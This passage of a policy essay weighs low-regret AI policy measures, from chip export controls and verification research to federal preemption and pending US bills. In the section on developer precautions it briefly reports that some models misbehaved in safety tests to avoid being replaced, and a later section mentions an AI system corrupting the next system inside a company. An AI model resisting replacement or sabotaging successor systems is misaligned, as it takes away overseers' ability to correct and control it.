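The value of this research is almost entirely option value. Suppose a programme costs $100 million, there is a 10% chance that governments will want an agreement in time, and there is a 20% chance that the technology will work well enough. The programme then has a 2% chance of being useful and breaks even if the agreement would be worth $5 billion. For anyone who thinks an agreement might prevent a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, it would easily be worth that much. The research is low-regret but not no-regret, because most of the money would be wasted if the danger is not real. Some of the work could still help companies protect their data or prove that they had kept hazardous biology out of a model's training.

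The Institute for Progress acknowledges weaknesses in its proposal in the footnotes. A cheater might disguise training as ordinary use or tamper with the meters. Extra verification equipment can give hackers new ways into a secure data centre. A foreign government may distrust a system that the United States helped to build. No mock contest will test the equipment as hard as a real intelligence agency would. If a government trusted a faulty system, it might slow its own research while its rival carried on in secret, and would be worse off than with no agreement.

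All the methods also assume that dangerous research needs a large and visible amount of computing power. The Institute for Progress reports that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year. At that rate, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 100 in two years, and those would be much easier to hide.

People who expect governments to slow AI development too often will see even the option to do so as harmful, because it makes a mistaken slowdown more likely. The Institute for Progress replies that without targeted methods, a complete pause may be the only way to pace AI development. That is a good reply only to people who think governments will eventually act anyway.

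### Chip controls and data centres

Seven recommendations aim to lengthen the American lead over China. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and that its best models are about eight months ahead. Tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them could raise the computing advantage to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on American models' answers might add about seven more months, according to an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years. The list also includes a recommendation that Congress make it easier to build power lines and data centres in the United States.

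These controls cost much more than CAISI. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The Institute for Progress points out that chips are scarce, so a chip Nvidia doesn't sell in China can go to an American customer. Lost sales are therefore not the same as a loss to society. But restrictions on billions of dollars of trade are hard to call cheap if the danger isn't real.

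Export controls on chips could also backfire. In an opinion article for Townhall, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that Congress, with his vote, put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons in 1998 to keep rocket technology from China. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American rules. He sees the same thing happening with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips within China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a fair warning, but the Huawei figure is weaker evidence, because China might have built up its chip industry without any controls, and controls on chipmaking machines may have kept Huawei from shipping more.

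The larger doubt is how a longer lead would make anyone safer. If the danger comes from the first company to automate its research, and that company is American, slowing China does not delay the danger. Building more data centres in the US might even bring it closer. A lead helps only afterwards, if the leading company uses the extra months to be careful. The Institute for Progress argues that a secure lead would make caution easier to justify, which is plausible, since fear of losing to China is a common argument against slowing down. But none of these seven recommendations requires a company to use its lead for safety, and a company with twice as many chips could use them to go faster.

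Whether the label fits here depends on forecasts and on whose losses count. Under the fourth criterion, a measure must not hold back the more cautious countries, so export controls qualify only if the United States is more cautious than China. Data centres are just as divisive. In a Gallup poll cited by the Institute for Progress, a supermajority of Americans opposed having one in their own area, and fourteen states have considered a moratorium. The institute sees a moratorium as the kind of badly reasoned policy that preparation should prevent, but someone who wants AI to advance more slowly would see it as a precaution and think faster construction adds to the danger.

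Better power lines benefit everybody, and the plan would offer developers quick permits only in places that volunteered and received legally guaranteed benefits in return. Those parts could be no-regret. The export controls may still be wise, but they are a bet on how China would respond and what American companies would do with more time.

### A package or a menu?

Fist and colleagues present 23 measures that each meet their criteria, so a government should be able to pick among them. Many can stand alone, such as a system for detecting new diseases, which doesn't need a chip registry.

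Other recommendations depend on one another. Four of them describe one verification consortium and its projects, so the last three make little sense without the first. Verification also works only if each side is confident that the other has no large hidden data centres, and a separate recommendation gives intelligence agencies the task of checking this. The proposed registry of chip sales would be more complete if controls on chipmaking machines ensured that nearly all AI chips came from American companies.

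Some of the recommendations are in tension with each other. American companies would publish more about how AI research works, but also keep their methods from Chinese competitors. The government would restrict China's access to chips while negotiating with China about safety. The Institute for Progress expects the restrictions to give American negotiators leverage, but Chinese officials could equally take them as proof that the United States wants to use safety as an excuse.

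The list therefore consists of several small packages and some separate items. Applying the marginal test to each package and each separate item would keep export controls from seeming low-regret just because they are listed alongside cheap and widely useful policies.

### A developer's precautions for its own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has applied the same reasoning to the uncertainty about whether AI models can have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for the models themselves. In August 2025 it let two of its models end conversations in its chat service with users who persisted in abuse. It said it was highly uncertain whether the models had moral status and was looking for low-cost measures in case they did. That November it promised to preserve the parameters of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists, and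 to interview models before retiring them.

If models have no welfare, little is lost by letting them end conversations or by preserving their parameters. A user whose conversation ends can start another at once, and storing a model's parameters costs little compared with training it. Some models misbehaved in safety tests to avoid being replaced, and a promise to preserve them might also weaken that tendency. The clearest risk is that a model cuts off a person in crisis, so Anthropic told the models not to end a conversation if someone might be in immediate danger.

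Even if models have welfare, the measure might not help them. It assumes that abusive conversations are bad for them and that a model's inclination to leave is a guide to what is good for it. A model might suffer in ways it was never trained to express, or get nothing from leaving. So the measures are low-regret because they cost so little, not because anyone has shown that they help. The same argument doesn't justify expensive measures. Keeping every old model running for the public, for example, would cost enough that Anthropic would need a better reason than the mere possibility that models have welfare.

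### Resilience instead of extraordinary powers

Some critics accept that people will misuse AI but would rather prepare society for the damage than restrict the technology. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes this argument in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify exceptional government action. It argues that interventions are more extraordinary, and need stronger justification, the more they restrict people because of harm that has not yet happened, burden people who did not cause the harm, or bypass the normal lawmaking process.

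The essay bases its argument on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Controlling them has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and it has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The essay argues that AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and rivals catch up within months. If a government tried to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, they would spread despite its controls, and it would have to add more. It might start with tests before release, then license models, then restrict published research. If these controls delay the spread by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for it.

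This is a strong argument for resilience against misuse, because better defences protect people regardless of who attacks or which model the attacker uses. Resilience also fits the low-regret standard better than most of the 23 recommendations. The Institute for Progress proposes spending $80 million a year on early warning of new diseases, requiring companies that sell DNA to check their customers and orders, and using AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software. Diseases and hackers already exist, so these measures could well be worth their cost even if advanced AI never became dangerous.

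Resilience takes time to build, however, and restrictions are supposed to provide that time. The Institute for Progress says that biological attacks are faster and cheaper to prepare than defences against them, and benefit more from AI. A few months' delay could therefore be valuable if defenders used it. AI as Normal Technology partly allows for this, saying that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders a head start. It calls export controls on chips a modest intervention but doubts that they can keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

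Repaired software and stockpiled masks would limit the harm from a criminal with a capable model, but they might do much less about an AI system that corrupted the next system inside a company before any outsider could respond. The argument mostly leaves this second risk aside. The essay itself attributes the lack of investment so far to a federal government that has become too slow at ordinary policymaking. The plan needs that policymaking to improve, so the plan is less certain to happen than its low cost suggests.

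### The charge that low-regret measures are too weak

The opposite objection is that measures nobody could regret don't do much. If companies are within a few years of automating their research, a government that spends those years collecting reports may document a disaster well but do nothing to prevent it. Preparatory measures such as a reporting duty also let politicians tell voters that they have dealt with AI.

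Displacement is clearest when a law forbids stronger rules. Congress can override state law, a power called federal preemption. A federal *floor* sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a *ceiling* stops them from going further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft bill that would have blocked state rules for three years, and a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

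Suppose a weak federal rule would bring a net gain of 8, and stronger state rules would bring 16 instead. If the federal rule is a ceiling, which states can't exceed, the gain is 8. With no federal rule, the average gain is 16 times the chance that the states act. The ceiling therefore leaves people worse off on average if that chance is above one half, even though it costs little and does good. If the federal rule is a floor, which states can exceed, and the chance is one half, the average gain is 12, because people get 16 when the states act and 8 when they don't.

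Any test of whether a measure is low-regret should therefore consider its alternatives. The Institute for Progress supports the transparency provisions of the FRONTIER Act but treats the bill's broader regulation as outside the scope of its report. A legislator, however, has to vote on the whole bill, which as introduced included a ceiling.

Supporters of modest measures have a good answer when the stronger measure is only hypothetical, because refusing a useful rule in the hope of a better one can leave the public with neither. A reporting duty may also make stronger rules more likely by revealing incidents that voters would not tolerate. The objection to modest measures is serious when stronger rules already exist or are close to passing, as they are in several states.

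### How Congress bundles its votes

Members of Congress rarely get to vote on an AI measure by itself. They often attach such measures to a must-pass bill, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law that has passed every year for about half a century. A member who dislikes a new chip rule would then have to vote against the entire defence bill to stop it.

The real decisions happen earlier, when the House and Senate reconcile their versions of the defence bill and a few party leaders and committee chairs decide what to attach. Lobbying therefore concentrates on them. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got negotiators to remove a measure that would have given American customers priority in buying its chips. A provision may also survive in a weaker form. According to Eastland, one of the 2026 chip bills would have banned companies such as ASML from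 servicing certain machines in China, but negotiators changed the ban to a requirement for American permission.

Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill does not guarantee that it becomes law. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

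Legislators also build bundles by trading votes. Suppose three groups of equal size value two measures as follows:

| Group | Reporting duty | Ceiling on state laws | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants safety rules | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Wants one national rule | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Wants states to decide | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each measure fails alone by two groups to one, but the pair passes by the same margin, even though its total losses exceed its total gains. If the third group lost only 1 from each measure, the votes would be the same, but the pair would produce a net gain of 2. From a majority for a bundle, we can therefore infer little about whether it does more good than harm, and nothing about which part is responsible.

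This is roughly the trade in the federal AI bills. The June draft combined transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent checks with the three-year limit on state laws. Companies might accept reporting duties to get a single national standard, and safety advocates might accept some preemption to get those duties. Both can gain from such a deal, but an advocate who calls the reporting duties low-regret should say what she would give up for them.

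### The bills and laws in December 2026

The three chip bills are the closest to becoming federal law. By 4 December, congressional leaders and the relevant chairs had agreed to attach them to the defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a November version of the first bill that would have made the ban permanent. The arguments about computing power and lead time had been available for months, but the roundup traces the sudden support for the bills to a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive admitted an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent.

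Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned in November that disputes over military spending and Iran had left the defence bill's future uncertain, despite its long record. Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law either. Its original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, targeting laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, published an outline of a new version that would set federal minimums and let more protective state laws stand. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also add audits of automated AI research, and her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The changes would make the bill stronger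 but give industry less reason to support it.

No federal statute currently overrides state AI laws. The Trump administration has tried to discourage them through measures including a Justice Department task force that challenges them in court and a threat to withhold some broadband funding (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado replaced its AI law in May with one that has fewer safety and testing requirements, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

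Even a modest measure can fail, as one did in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and giving whistleblowers a right to sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia told a panel in December that he would reintroduce it in the next session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A federal ceiling would void much of his bill. The bill could stand under a federal floor if it were more protective than the federal law, but someone would have to decide which of two different sets of duties protects people more.
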